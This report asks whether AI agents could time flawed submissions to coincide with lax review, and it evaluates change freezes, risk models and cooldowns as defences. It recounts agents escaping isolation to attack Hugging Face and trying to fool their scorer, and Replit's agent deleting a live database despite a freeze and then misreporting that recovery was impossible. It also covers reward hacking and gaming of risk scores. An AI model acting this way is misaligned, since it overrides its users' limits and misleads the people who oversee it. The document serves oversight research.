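We have found no incident report or published experiment in which an AI system learned to submit work for review at times when reviewers were careless.

The best place to look for evidence is an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke out of their isolation and attacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Most were trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

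Agents joined the attack fastest between 8 and 9 a.m. UTC on 11 July, which was between 1 and 2 a.m. on a Saturday in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. This timing has a more ordinary explanation than strategy. One agent had found working passwords on the Friday and a way into Hugging Face's systems that night, and others joined within hours of hearing about it. OpenAI had also started new batches of agents on the Friday and Saturday. METR sorted the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and none of the categories concerned the time or whether staff were awake.

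The agents often reasoned about getting past automatic security checks, but only rarely and weakly about avoiding notice by people. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary by one of the investigators, gives a malicious pull request with a misleading description as typical of the worst cases. That agent disguised what it submitted, but there is no indication that it chose when to submit it.

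The closest example of an AI choosing its moment involved only AI agents. One agent announced a risky step on the message board, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. The short deadline left the others little chance to object, but the agent did not look for a time when they would be inattentive.

METR's report describes no such case, but this is only moderately reassuring. The investigators looked for attempts to deceive people, but didn't search specifically for timing. They covered one week and relied on AI systems to read most of the material. The agents were also trying to satisfy an automatic scorer, which works the same way at all hours, so they had little reason to consider whether anyone was asleep.

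Some of the agents' other behavior makes strategic timing look more feasible. They could evidently tell the time, since a message posted at 21:13 UTC carried the label "OS2113". They also pooled their observations and built an automatic log to try to predict when their computers would reset, because they hoped a reset would help them cheat. Their early forecasts were overconfident and, unsurprisingly given so few observations, wrong. But hundreds of agents that share a record of approvals could collect 96 results very quickly.

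The investigators had less information about time than the agents did. The records OpenAI supplied gave approximate start and end times for each agent but no times for individual actions, so METR had to reconstruct those. A company that keeps its records this way would struggle to tell whether its agents tend to act at certain hours.

The agents also spent days trying to get around a check that OpenAI had never set up. They had read that the scorer might inspect how they reached their answers. Like the managers who save bad news for Fridays, they acted on a belief they had never tested against their own results.

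### Reasons to expect little of it

Developers train coding agents largely on automatic tests. Cursor describes one such method for Composer 2.5, in which an agent removes a feature from a working program and the model in training has to rebuild it and pass the original tests. With a reward like this, *a*(*t*) is the same at every hour, so the model can't learn anything about timing. Composer still found unexpected ways to score well, so training on automatic tests doesn't make a model honest, but it teaches the model to exploit flaws in the tests rather than times when reviewers are lax.

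The training data may also not reveal the time of day, either directly or through clues in the task, in which case the model can't learn to connect the hour with approval. Hiding the time from the agent after training would be less effective, because a request marked "urgent" or a description of an outage would still reveal a period of pressure.

Slow feedback is a more mixed argument. Changes often wait many hours for approval, as they do on Gerrit, so the link between submission time and approval will be weak. But slowness protects approval gates only when the approval itself is slow. If a change is approved within minutes and its flaw is found months later, the proposer still gets the reward for approval without the penalty for the flaw.

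Inattention can also lead to rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system that trains a model on whether programmers accept its suggestions. If the programmer doesn't accept within ten seconds, the system counts a rejection. More of the model's suggestions would count as rejected when people were away or distracted, so it would learn to make them when users were attentive. The opposite would happen if the system treated silence as consent.

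Strategic timing is therefore unlikely for an agent that trains on tests and sends its pull requests to a queue. It is most plausible for an agent that works alongside a developer, gets approval within seconds and trains on those approvals, because the agent's actions, the reviewer's tiredness and the reward all occur within the same few minutes. Judging by the experiments, even that agent is more likely to learn a habit of cutting corners when the user is tired than a plan to wait for the weekend.

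### A test with random review times

A company could test whether review is weaker at certain times, and whether agents exploit this, by putting a random delay between submission and review. The agent could submit a change at any time, and a computer would randomly schedule its review for that afternoon, late in the evening or during a simulated outage. Some changes would contain planted flaws. The test would run on a copy of the company's software that no customer uses, and the flaws would be harmless even there.

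The delay lets researchers separate the reviewers' behaviour from the agent's. They would compare the reviewers' catch rates for the planted flaws by time of review. They would then leave out the planted flaws and compare the agent's own flaws by time of submission. Suppose that 40% of the agent's Friday evening changes were flawed, compared with 20% of the rest. Tired reviewers couldn't explain that difference, but harder tasks could, so the researchers would also have to assign tasks at random.

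Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors to check reviewers, and cite research on airport security, where the method is established. They also suggest tracking whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as much. They warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to judge individual employees. Reviewers should therefore know about the test and agree to take part, and the company should report results only for groups.

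The drawback of the random delay is that it removes the pattern an agent might learn, so researchers would need simulated reviewers to test whether training can teach an agent to exploit timing. One set could catch 70% of flaws by day and 50% at night, and another could catch 66% at all hours, which is the same average if a fifth of the flawed changes arrive at night. If agents trained with the first set sent more of their flawed changes at night than agents trained with the second, the timing of the rewards must have caused the difference.

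The same simulation could test reward, selection and planning separately. In one version, researchers would retrain the agents with approvals as the reward. In another, they would keep whichever agent got the most approvals, without any retraining. In a third, they would leave the model unchanged and give it a log of past reviews. Each version would need several separately trained or chosen agents, because a thousand submissions from a single agent could all reflect one accident of its training. None of these agents should work on real software.

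Researchers should also run the simulation with the pattern reversed, so that reviewers are careful on Friday nights and careless on Tuesday mornings. If the agent moved its flawed changes to Tuesday, it would have learned the timing from its rewards. If it kept sending them on Friday night, it would be acting on an assumption about timing absorbed from human writing, and changing the rewards might not be enough to stop it.

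## What change freezes achieve

A company can block changes on Friday nights without first finding out whether anyone exploits lax approval then. Many companies freeze changes at weekends, on holidays or during big events, and they tend to have fewer outages during the freezes. The drop in outages doesn't by itself show that reviewers are careless at those times, because stopping changes would prevent outages in any week.

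### Facebook's quiet weeks

Facebook's services failed less often when its engineers were away or busy with other work. In *Fail at Scale* (2015), Facebook engineer Maurer analyzed when the company's services missed their internal reliability targets. The targets were strict, so most incidents were too minor for users to notice. Far fewer happened on weekends, although traffic to the site was steady all week. In one six-month period, the only two weeks without incidents were Christmas week and the week when employees write peer reviews.

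The drop in incidents during the peer-review week is especially informative because staff were at work and the site was presumably as busy as usual, but engineers were writing about their colleagues instead of changing the software. Automatic alerts recorded the incidents, so the count didn't depend on people noticing them. Maurer concluded that the systems mostly recovered from broken machines by themselves and that people's changes caused much of the trouble. The messaging company Slack similarly found that its own changes triggered 73% of the incidents that affected customers.

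None of this shows that Facebook's weekend reviewers were careful. Suppose developers submit 1,000 changes on a weekday, 20 of them flawed, and reviewers stop 15 of the 20. On Saturday they submit 200 changes, four of them flawed, and reviewers stop only one. Five flaws get through on the weekday and three on Saturday, so Saturday looks safer even though reviewers catch only 25% of the flawed changes that day, compared with 75% on the weekday. To compare the reviewers, we would need the number of changes on each day, which Maurer doesn't give, and the share of them that were flawed.

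A change freeze would prevent outages in any period, so a company needs a further reason to freeze one period rather than another, such as weaker review, fewer people to repair a fault, or customers who would suffer more from it. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu et al., 2025) reports that Meta's two main reasons are that outages do more harm during special events and that they disturb engineers at weekends and on holidays. Both reasons would apply even if review were as careful in those periods as at any other time.

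### Full blocks, higher sign-off and risk scores

The simplest kind of freeze blocks all changes. Meta's early "red zone" freezes worked this way, though developers could obtain exceptions. Engineers objected that the freezes held up even changes to internal tools, which could not cause an outage for users.

Amazon requires more senior approval for changes made during a freeze. *Code Freezes* (Orosz, 2023) describes "restricted" days, usually around Black Friday, Christmas and the company's own big events, when Amazon's deployment systems block releases automatically and only a director can approve an exception. On "blocked" days, which Amazon usually announces at short notice, for example during a large outage, an exception needs a vice president's approval. Ordinary changes therefore become harder to approve during such an outage, while the fix can go through the usual emergency procedure,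 which makes approval easier.

A director probably knows less about the code than the usual reviewer, so the extra signature may add little checking, but it does make proposers think about whether a change is worth requesting. Meta reported that during a three-day freeze in July 2023, developers asked managers to release 1.0% of all changes, and managers approved 0.28%, or about one request in four. That doesn't look like rubber-stamping, although some requests may have lapsed before a manager decided on them.

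But developers released another 8.8% of changes themselves by selecting a reason from a list of acceptable ones, with no manager involved. That was about 30 times as many changes as the managers released. A freeze would hardly restrict an AI agent that could select its own reason.

### How Meta decides what to hold

Meta now blocks only the changes most likely to cause an outage. It first asked experts to name the riskiest folders of code. In a test on past data, this approach would have held 27.3% of changes, including those that caused about 38% of outages. If a statistical model had held the same number of changes, they would have included those that caused 60.8% of outages.

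The model gives each change a score based on about a dozen features. The strongest signs of danger are that a file in the change was involved in an earlier outage, that the code belongs to a critical service, and that the change is large. The model multiplies each feature by a weight learned from past outages, adds the results to get *z*, and converts *z* to a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

Suppose a routine change has *z* = −7, a risk of 0.09%. If the online shop's payment change touches a file with a previous outage (adding 1.5) and belongs to a critical service (adding 1), *z* rises to −4.5 and the risk to 1.1%. These weights are invented, but the real risks are also small. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about two changes in a thousand cause an outage at Meta.

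To hold 10% of changes, staff run the model on several months of past changes and use the score that 10% of them exceeded as the threshold. They can make a freeze stricter or looser by moving this threshold, without changing the model.

*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 181,052 changes from one part of Meta. Those changes had caused 305 outages. The model was trained only on earlier changes, as it would have to be in real use. Engineers had traced each outage to the change responsible, so the data are much more reliable than data obtained by searching commit messages for the word "fix".

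| Period | Share of changes held | Outages captured by the model | Outages captured by random holding | Changes held for each outage captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekends | 5% | 18.7% (57) | 5% (about 15) | 159 |
| Medium impact on users | 10% | 27.9% (85) | 10% (about 31) | 213 |
| High impact, such as Black Friday | 50% | 84.6% (258) | 50% (about 153) | 351 |

At the weekend setting, the model catches almost four times as many outage-causing changes as holding changes at random would, but it still lets through four of every five. At the strictest setting, it catches only 1.7 times as many. The advantage shrinks as a freeze holds more changes, because holding half of all changes at random would already catch half of those that cause outages.

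Language models that read the code did better than the older model, which couldn't tell a harmless edit to a comment from a dangerous edit to the same file. The best language model captured 26.2%, 42.3% and 88.5% of outages at the three settings.

A change that the model holds on Friday can still cause an outage later, because the developer can wait and merge the same code on Monday. If a tired colleague approved it on Friday evening and nobody looks again, the flaw still reaches customers, but when more engineers are around to fix it. Mockus and colleagues write that this delay is the main purpose of the weekend freezes. During longer freezes, Meta also tells developers why the model held a change and what would lower the change's score.

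Neither paper lists the hour or weekday of approval among the model's features. The date affects only how many changes Meta holds, so the model would give a change the same score whether its reviewer was fresh or exhausted. Mockus and colleagues tested the number of reviewers as a feature and found that changes with more reviewers were more likely to cause outages. This is a selection effect, since engineers ask for more reviewers when a change looks dangerous.

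An AI proposer might learn to get a lower risk score without making its changes safer. Liu and colleagues show an example screen in which Meta's system flags a developer's test plan as only two characters long and prompts for a fuller one. An agent can write a long test plan in seconds, whether or not it runs the tests. Hiding a file's history of causing outages would be harder. Meta's model also learned from accidents, so it may not detect deliberate sabotage, such as a backdoor like the one in XZ Utils, which needn't cause an outage.

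### The winter of 2023

Meta's largest published trial ran from mid-November 2023 into January and included several freezes. The model held 16% of changes, and developers released about a third of those by giving a reason. Compared with the winter before, Meta merged 42% more changes and had 52% fewer outages, and the cost of dealing with outages fell by 47%.

From the first winter to the second, the number of changes rose by 42% and the number of outages fell by 52%. Each change was therefore about 66% less likely to cause an outage.

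The risk scores probably can't explain all of it. Suppose holding 16% of changes had caught 60.8% of outages, as holding 27.3% did in the historical test, and none of the held changes went ahead. The remaining 84% of changes would have caused 39% of the outages, making each one about 53% less risky than with no freeze. The real system held fewer changes than in that test and released many of them, and Meta had a freeze the previous winter too. Unless the model worked much better in practice than in the tests, something else must have helped.

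Meta may have improved its testing during the year, or the first winter may have been unusually bad. The number of outages in months without a freeze would help separate these causes. If outages had also fallen by 40% in those months, the new system would account only for the further 20% drop, from 60 to 48. Mockus and colleagues don't report this comparison or the actual number of outages in either winter.

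Their account of the July freeze has a similar gap. They write in one place that Meta had no outages over the three days, and in another that it had no major ones. The part of Meta that supplied the 305 outages averaged about three a day that summer, so three days with none would be striking, though going that long without a major one might be normal.

Even so, the winter result is good evidence that Meta could let far more changes through during a freeze without more outages. Meta also reports that in 2024 it merged more than 10,000 changes with "minimal production impact" during a big event that would previously have required a full freeze. At the rates in the test data, 10,000 average changes would cause about 17 outages, and 10,000 from the safer half would cause about five.

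### Prime Video's live events

To protect live broadcasts such as American football, Amazon's Prime Video blocks all changes, although only about 5% of its changes cause incidents. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Suh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could identify that 5%, using 2,980 past changes, of which 149 had caused incidents.

Their best model found 79% of the risky changes, and 93% of the changes it flagged were risky. It therefore flagged about 127 changes, including 117 of the 149 risky ones, and cleared about 2,850, of which 32 were risky. If only the cleared changes went ahead, the share that cause incidents would fall from 5% to about 1%, but a full freeze would let through far fewer than 32 risky changes.

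This looks far better than the result for Meta's model, where only one in 159 flagged changes caused an outage at the weekend setting. Much of the difference is because risky changes were about 30 times as common in Prime Video's data. The test was also easier because Kurup and colleagues mixed changes from different dates, so the model could learn from later changes to predict earlier ones. Closely related changes could also have appeared in both the training and the test data. On a public collection of changes from other projects, 69% of the flagged changes were risky.

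Nobody has yet used the model during a live event. It is meant to flag risky changes for a person to review, not block them automatically. That would replace a full block with a reviewer's judgement during a big match, when a delay may seem harmful and the reviewer may be under pressure. The overall catch rate would then depend on how carefully people checked the flagged changes, which the study didn't test.

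### An automated reviewer for safe changes

Meta also uses its risk scores to decide which changes need no human reviewer. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called RADAR, which reviews up to 25,000 changes a day. Meta built it because AI had helped developers produce more code than their colleagues could review. Changes per developer rose 51% in a year, and the share reviewed within 24 hours fell.

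RADAR is designed to handle low-risk changes. By default, it considers only the safest 5% of changes written by people. For changes by AI agents, the limit is 20%, or 50% for types of task with a good record. A language model then checks the code for safe kinds of edit, such as deleting unused code or adding tests. If it finds a sign of danger or its confidence is too low, the change goes to a person. RADAR also excludes human-written changes that are under a freeze.

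Among the 535,290 changes RADAR had reviewed, the rate at which developers later reversed changes was a third of the rate for other changes, and the rate of production incidents was one fiftieth. These figures are little help in judging whether RADAR reviews better than people, because it gets the easy cases. In the test on 181,052 changes, the safer half had less than a fifth of the riskier half's outage rate, before any reviewer was taken into account. RADAR mostly works with a selection safer than that half.

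To compare RADAR with human reviewers fairly, Meta could randomly assign eligible changes to one or the other, plant harmless flaws among them, and measure the share of flaws each catches by hour. An automated reviewer doesn't get tired at three in the morning, so an AI proposer would have less to gain from waiting until then. But the proposer could look for mistakes that RADAR makes at every hour, as models trained on automatic tests learn to look for mistakes in the tests.

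RADAR might help human reviewers more than it replaces them. If it handles the routine changes, they have more time for the risky ones, including those waiting at the end of a freeze.

### A rush before and a backlog after

A freeze gives developers a deadline. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Avoid code freezes*, a guide for its software teams, warns that people may release work that isn't ready to get it in before the freeze. A faulty change can then cause an outage during the freeze, when it is hardest to repair. Linux and Chrome had a similar rush before their release deadlines. Meta's published results don't include the number or quality of changes in the days before a freeze.

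Holding only the riskiest changes should reduce the rush, because most developers no longer have a deadline to beat, but those who still do are the ones with the riskiest changes. A company could tighten the limit on risk over several days, so that changes don't all have to go in by the same afternoon. An AI agent that can read the company calendar would also find a gradual tightening harder to exploit than a fixed deadline.

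Changes also pile up during a freeze. In *On Friday Deploys* (2025), Charity Majors, an engineer who co-founded the monitoring company Honeycomb, compares the pile to a snowdrift that hides grenades until January. If payments start failing after a shop releases one change, the engineers know which change to reverse. If they release 20 together, the fault could be in any one of them or in how any two of them interact, and there are 190 such pairs.

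The closest thing to data on the backlog is again Meta's July freeze, which delayed 17% of changes by no more than three days. That is a small backlog compared with two weeks of everyone's work. Mockus and colleagues also don't report whether outages rose when Meta released the delayed changes, so even this case doesn't show whether releasing a backlog causes outages.

A freeze can reduce outages while it lasts but increase the total, because teams rush changes out before it and release a backlog afterward. Suppose a two-week freeze cuts outages from ten to four, but the rush adds three in the week before and the backlog adds four in the week after. The company has one more outage overall, even though outages fell 60% during the freeze. The freeze might still be worthwhile if an outage on Black Friday costs far more than one in January.

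Majors recommends freezing merges instead of deployments, so that merged changes don't pile up unreleased. Developers could then deploy each change separately after the freeze, which makes faults easier to trace. But they can still write code and open pull requests during the freeze, so part of the backlog would move to the review queue.

AI agents could make that queue much longer because they keep working through holidays. Agents that open 40 pull requests a day would leave 400 after a ten-day freeze, so the freeze itself would put reviewers under pressure when they return. Limiting how many pull requests each agent can have open would prevent this, but it would leave some agents idle.

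### Losing practice

Teams that deploy every day get good at it. The Ministry of Justice argues that a freeze replaces this routine with an exception procedure that people may first have to use during an incident, late at night, when the person who must sign off may be unreachable. Even well-documented procedures are easy to get wrong the first time.

Software can also fail because nobody has changed it. Deployments usually restart a program, which clears slow faults such as memory leaks, where the program gradually uses up the computer's memory. Majors bets that something will break if a team that normally deploys daily stops for two weeks. Her remedy is to run the deployment process every day or two without new code. This seems to take little effort, and it also keeps the team in practice. Facebook's incident-free Christmas suggests that a single quiet week needn't do harm, at least at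 a company with such well-automated systems.

The main evidence in *Deploys* that freezes make systems less stable is Majors's comparison of two companies where she worked. Parse discouraged deployments on Fridays and stopped them around holidays. About a third of its deployments set off alerts, and engineers were woken a couple of times a week. Honeycomb deployed each change within half an hour of its merge, and nobody was woken more than a couple of times a year. Parse became more stable after it improved its monitoring and ended its freezes.

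The companies had similar products and some of the same engineers, so this is a better comparison than most anecdotes. But Honeycomb also had better monitoring and released one change at a time, and Majors credits those differences with much of the improvement. Parse improved its monitoring, released more often and ended freezes over the same period, so its history can't separate their effects either. Majors also acknowledges that she sells monitoring tools.

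Majors (2019) also objects that fixed rules stop engineers from developing judgement about when to deploy. That is a drawback for a team that learns from its mistakes. But a freeze is most useful when judgement is least reliable, such as at the end of a long day, and an AI agent may not have good judgement to protect.

She calls freezes "a hack, not a virtue", but considers them sensible for teams that can't usually find problems before their customers do, which she thinks is most teams. The Ministry of Justice accepts freezes that last a few days at most and cover a small group of systems, if the team also has a clear procedure for exceptions and a plan to make the next freeze unnecessary. Both mainly object to long freezes that become a permanent substitute for safer deployment.

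### A freeze that was only an instruction

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent from the software company Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, even though Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze". He had told it not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

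The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. He could, and The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation described how. When he questioned the agent, it said it had panicked after getting empty results from the database. A language model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, and there is no sign that the agent chose to act during the freeze because it expected less scrutiny.

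This freeze existed only as text in the agent's instructions. The agent still had access to the live database, so nothing stopped it when it failed to follow those instructions. On an Amazon restricted day, by contrast, the deployment system blocks a release until a director approves it, even if the proposer doesn't know about the restriction or has forgotten it.

Replit responded by changing what its agent could reach. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes a new, separate development database where users can test changes without touching customers' data. According to Replit's documentation, the agent's sessions now connect to this database, while the published app uses another. An agent that ignores a freeze can still ruin the development copy, but it can't directly delete the live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, also promised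 a mode that would let users plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

An enforced freeze has to cover every way of making a change. Blocking merges wouldn't have protected Lemkin, because the agent could delete the database without merging anything. Cloudflare's killswitch bypassed the gradual process the company used for new software. A company freezing an agent's work therefore has to suspend the agent's access to live databases and settings as well as its ability to merge code. It also has to keep the agent from granting itself an exception, which would have been difficult at the company where agents submitted approvals through the technical lead's account.

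## Cooling-off periods and the emergency exemption

A change freeze covers only dates marked in advance. A cooling-off period delays every change by a minimum time, so it also covers outages and bad nights that nobody foresaw. The online shop could put the wait before approval, by requiring each pull request to be open for 24 hours first, or after approval, by holding each change for 24 hours before it goes live.

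### What can happen during a wait

A wait after approval gives other people time to object. If a tired engineer approves the payment change on a Wednesday night, a colleague who knows how many connections the servers have can still stop it on Thursday.

The wait also gives a rested reviewer time to check the change again. Suppose a tired reviewer approves 50% of flawed changes and a rested one approves 30%. If they miss flaws independently, both will approve only 15% of them. The real figure would be higher, because a flaw that is hard for one reviewer to spot is usually hard for the other, and people may skim a change that already has an approval.

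Requiring reviewers to wait before deciding on a change separates the time of the decision from the time of submission. If an AI agent submits its riskiest changes late on Friday, the reviewer might then read them at a better time.

Neither kind of wait helps if nobody examines the change during it. eMudhra's guessable keys survived for 16 months, and developers took an average of 1.4 years to fix Linux bugs. A company's own change could easily go unexamined, since no customer runs it during the wait and so nobody can find a flaw by using it. The company therefore has to assign someone to check it, such as through a second review or a slow set of tests.

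The easiest useful step may be to message the person whose name is on an approval. At Manji's company, where agents submitted approvals through the technical lead's account, a message and a day's delay would have let the lead cancel any approval the lead hadn't meant to give.

Some waiting periods have little to do with finding flaws. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which is work to make AI more powerful. Anthropic is trying this as an experiment, apparently to slow that research down. The wait has that effect even if nobody examines the model in the meantime.

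### Fixed, random and staffed-hours delays

A fixed waiting period can leave the reviewer as tired as before. If a team requires 24 hours before a decision, a change submitted at 2 AM on Saturday comes up for approval at 2 AM on Sunday. Any wait of whole days keeps the same hour, and a seven-day wait also keeps the same weekday. A proposer who wants a decision at a particular time can therefore submit the change one waiting period earlier.

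Fixed waiting periods work better when the pressure to approve is temporary. After 24 hours, a three-hour outage is over and a release has usually gone out, so the reviewer no longer has that reason to hurry.

One alternative is a queue that opens only when reviewers are on duty. Another is a random delay, which stops the proposer from knowing when the decision will come. The table compares them for a proposer who sends every change at 2 AM on Saturday. It assumes reviewers let through 30% of flawed changes during a 40-hour working week and 50% at all other times.

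| Rule | When the reviewer decides | Flawed changes approved, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No wait | 2 AM Saturday | 50 |
| Fixed wait of 24 hours | 2 AM Sunday | 50 |
| Random wait of up to 24 hours | By 2 AM Sunday | 50 |
| Random wait of up to seven days | Any hour of the week | 45 |
| Queue open only in working hours | Monday | 30 |

A random wait makes the hour of submission irrelevant only if it spans the whole week. But many decisions then fall on nights and weekends, which make up 76% of the week. For an honest developer who submits on Tuesday afternoon, the wait would raise the share of flawed changes that get approved from 30% to 45%. The company would also need reviewers overnight.

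Picking a random slot within working hours keeps the figure at 30% and still hides the time from the proposer. Hiding the time is useful because some working hours are worse than others, such as the last hour before a release, and an agent that could see the calendar might aim for that hour.

Like a freeze, however, a staffed-hours queue creates a backlog. If AI agents open 40 pull requests a day and the queue closes from 4 PM on Friday to 10 AM on Monday, 110 changes will be waiting when it opens. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them would take more than 27 hours, so Monday morning becomes the time to target. Limiting how many changes each reviewer takes in a day would prevent the rush, though some changes would wait until Wednesday.

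The hour when a change goes live needs the same attention. A change approved at six on Friday evening with a 24-hour wait reaches customers on Saturday evening, when few engineers are around to fix it.

Nobody appears to have compared these schedules in a trial with real code reviewers. The calculation favours staffed hours only if reviewers check changes better during them, which the PostgreSQL records suggest but don't prove.

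### Dependency cooldowns

The best evidence on cooling-off periods comes from dependencies, the packages written by other people that most programs rely on. Developers download them from public registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. A new version is available worldwide seconds after its maintainer publishes it.

Attackers exploit that speed by stealing a maintainer's credentials and publishing a malicious version of a popular package. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* describes a September 2025 attack on chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages, which have more than two billion combined weekly downloads. The malicious versions redirected cryptocurrency payments and were online for about two hours.

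Two hours is long enough for automatic tools to spread the code. Dependabot, GitHub's update tool, detects a new version and opens a pull request to install it. In some projects, other software then merges the request, so nobody has to read it.

A dependency cooldown makes these tools ignore a version until it has been public for a minimum time. Woodruff (2025), in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, examined ten attacks and found that eight had a window of opportunity of less than a week. A 14-day cooldown would have blocked nine of the ten.

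More recent attacks have been even shorter. Amazon Web Services' *Secure your npm and pip package updates in Amazon Linux* lists how long five of them lasted.

| Package | Time available to download | Date |
|---|---|---|
| TanStack | Half an hour | May 2026 |
| Bitwarden CLI | 93 minutes | April 2026 |
| axios | 2 to 3 hours | March 2026 |
| Nx | 4 to 5 hours | August 2025 |
| node-ipc | Under a day | May 2026 |

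A one-day cooldown would have blocked all five. Several of the malicious versions had valid records of where and how they were built, so a check of those records would have let them in, but a cooldown depends only on a version's age.

AWS chose its own examples, but a more systematic count had similar results. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, reconstructed 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026 in which someone published malicious versions with stolen credentials. The 41 malicious versions stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day wait 40. The five that stayed online for more than a day came from two attacks.

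The longest known time online was two and a half days, so a three-day wait would also have kept out 40 versions. The removal time of the remaining version is unknown. These data give little reason to prefer a week to three days.

Lists of known attacks are biased because they can't include attacks that nobody has discovered. Attacks that people notice quickly are overrepresented, so the true success rate of a short wait must be lower than 40 out of 41. The XZ Utils backdoor went unnoticed for about five weeks, so it would have outlasted a seven-day or 14-day wait.

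### Defaults and early adopters

Waiting before adopting a new package release has quickly become normal. According to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026), Dependabot has waited at least three days after a release before proposing an update since July 2026, unless a project chooses otherwise. Security updates are exempt. The package manager pnpm waits one day by default, but Santos-Grueiro describes this wait as loose because pnpm installs a newer version anyway if no older one fits. The wait is strict if developers set the period themselves. Gooding (2026) reports in *Rust 1.100 Will Add Dependency Cooldowns to Cargo* that the programming language Rust is adding an optional cooldown.

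*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects from July 2025 to April 2026, before the default changed. Only 135 (9%) had turned the cooldown on. None removed it permanently, and the few that removed it temporarily did so while dealing with technical faults.

Seven days was the most common choice, used in 64% of the settings that gave a general delay. This is weak evidence that a week is the right length, because at least 43 of the 135 projects added a cooldown after a security checker warned them, and zizmor, a checker that often prompted the change, objects by default to anything shorter than seven days. Tanaka and colleagues consider neither three nor seven days proven best.

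Waiting is inconvenient even when it doesn't delay a security fix. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes a company that sent all its downloads through a gate with a seven-day wait. The gate refused 71 downloads in 12 days, and the ones Jurković examined were ordinary new versions of ordinary tools. This is expected when attacks are rare. The wait inconveniences many honest proposers to stop an occasional dishonest one, so its value depends on how much damage the dishonest one would do.

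### Late fixes, patient attackers and free riders

The most obvious objection to a cooling-off period is that it delays security fixes, which gives attackers more time to exploit the holes. Dependabot largely avoids this by exempting security updates, and AWS shows how to turn off the wait for a single installation. But both approaches depend on someone correctly identifying which updates are urgent.

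A second worry is that attackers will adapt. Datadog Security Labs' *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) predicts that patient attackers will delay the harmful behaviour until the cooling-off period ends. Code that does nothing on installation takes longer to discover. The figures for past attacks come from a period when many targets updated almost immediately. Datadog found that half of the organisations it studied used at least one dependency within a day of its release, so attackers had no reason to wait.

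Attackers could also avoid the wait by adding a malicious file to an old version of a package, whose cooling-off period has already ended. PyPI plans to prevent this by refusing new files for any version more than 14 days old, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Adds 3-Day Dependabot Cooldown to Limit Poisoned Package Adoption* (2026).

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that waiting works only because other people install the new version first and get hacked. If everyone waited a week, attacks might surface a week later. How serious this problem is depends on who discovers attacks. Victims can discover an attack only after they install the package, but an automatic scanner can examine the package as soon as it is public. If scanners find most attacks, everyone can wait without delaying detection much. A good check would be to measure whether malicious versions stay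 online longer as more people adopt cooldowns.

The same essay proposes a central queue instead. A registry would hold each new version for a few days before releasing it to anyone, while scanners and volunteers examined it. Debian, a long-established version of Linux, makes packages wait at least two to ten days before they enter its testing edition. The registry would also tell all of a package's maintainers about each new version. This could expose a thief immediately, because the real maintainers would know they hadn't published it.

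A company's internal changes lack most of these advantages. Thousands of strangers and several security firms may examine a new version of axios, but perhaps three people can see the shop's payment change. The record of dependency cooldowns is good evidence that a short wait helps when many outsiders are looking, but much weaker evidence that it helps in a private queue, where the company has to supply the reviewers.

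### Votes that wait before taking effect

For years, some blockchain organisations have used time locks, which hold an approved proposal for a set period before it takes effect. Members vote with digital tokens, and software then carries out the decision automatically, which can include moving the organisation's money. OpenZeppelin's *TimelockController Vulnerability Post-mortem* describes time locks as a way to protect a project's team if someone takes over an administrator's account, and to protect the community from the team itself.

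The post-mortem concerns a flaw in OpenZeppelin's own time lock that let someone reduce the minimum wait to zero without waiting. A company could make the same mistake much more simply, by letting an agent edit the file that sets the cooling-off period. If that edit takes effect at once, the period gives no protection. An edit that shortens the period should take effect only after the existing period has passed.

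Beanstalk, a digital currency project, lost its money through its emergency procedure for approving proposals. According to Halborn, a security company, an emergency proposal could skip the standard process with a two-thirds vote after 24 hours. In April 2022 an attacker submitted malicious proposals, one of which claimed to be a donation to Ukraine, and waited 24 hours. In a single transaction, the attacker then briefly borrowed about $1 billion, used it to gain more than two thirds of the votes, and carried out the theft.

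*SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on such organisations, reports damage of about $182 million and a profit for the attacker of about $76 million. *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), a statement by the development team, Beanstalk Farms, reports that the attacker took about $77 million of users' assets.

The emergency route included a 24-hour wait, but it started when a change was proposed instead of after the vote. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) points out that Beanstalk also let people vote with tokens as soon as they acquired them. Members therefore had a day to notice a proposal that lacked the votes to pass, but no time to react once it had a majority. If the wait had started after the vote, they could have seen a sudden majority from an unknown account and responded. The team did pause the whole system once it learned of the theft.

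The theft took place on Easter Sunday, so the 24 hours covered part of a holiday weekend. Nothing in these accounts shows that the attacker chose the date for that reason.

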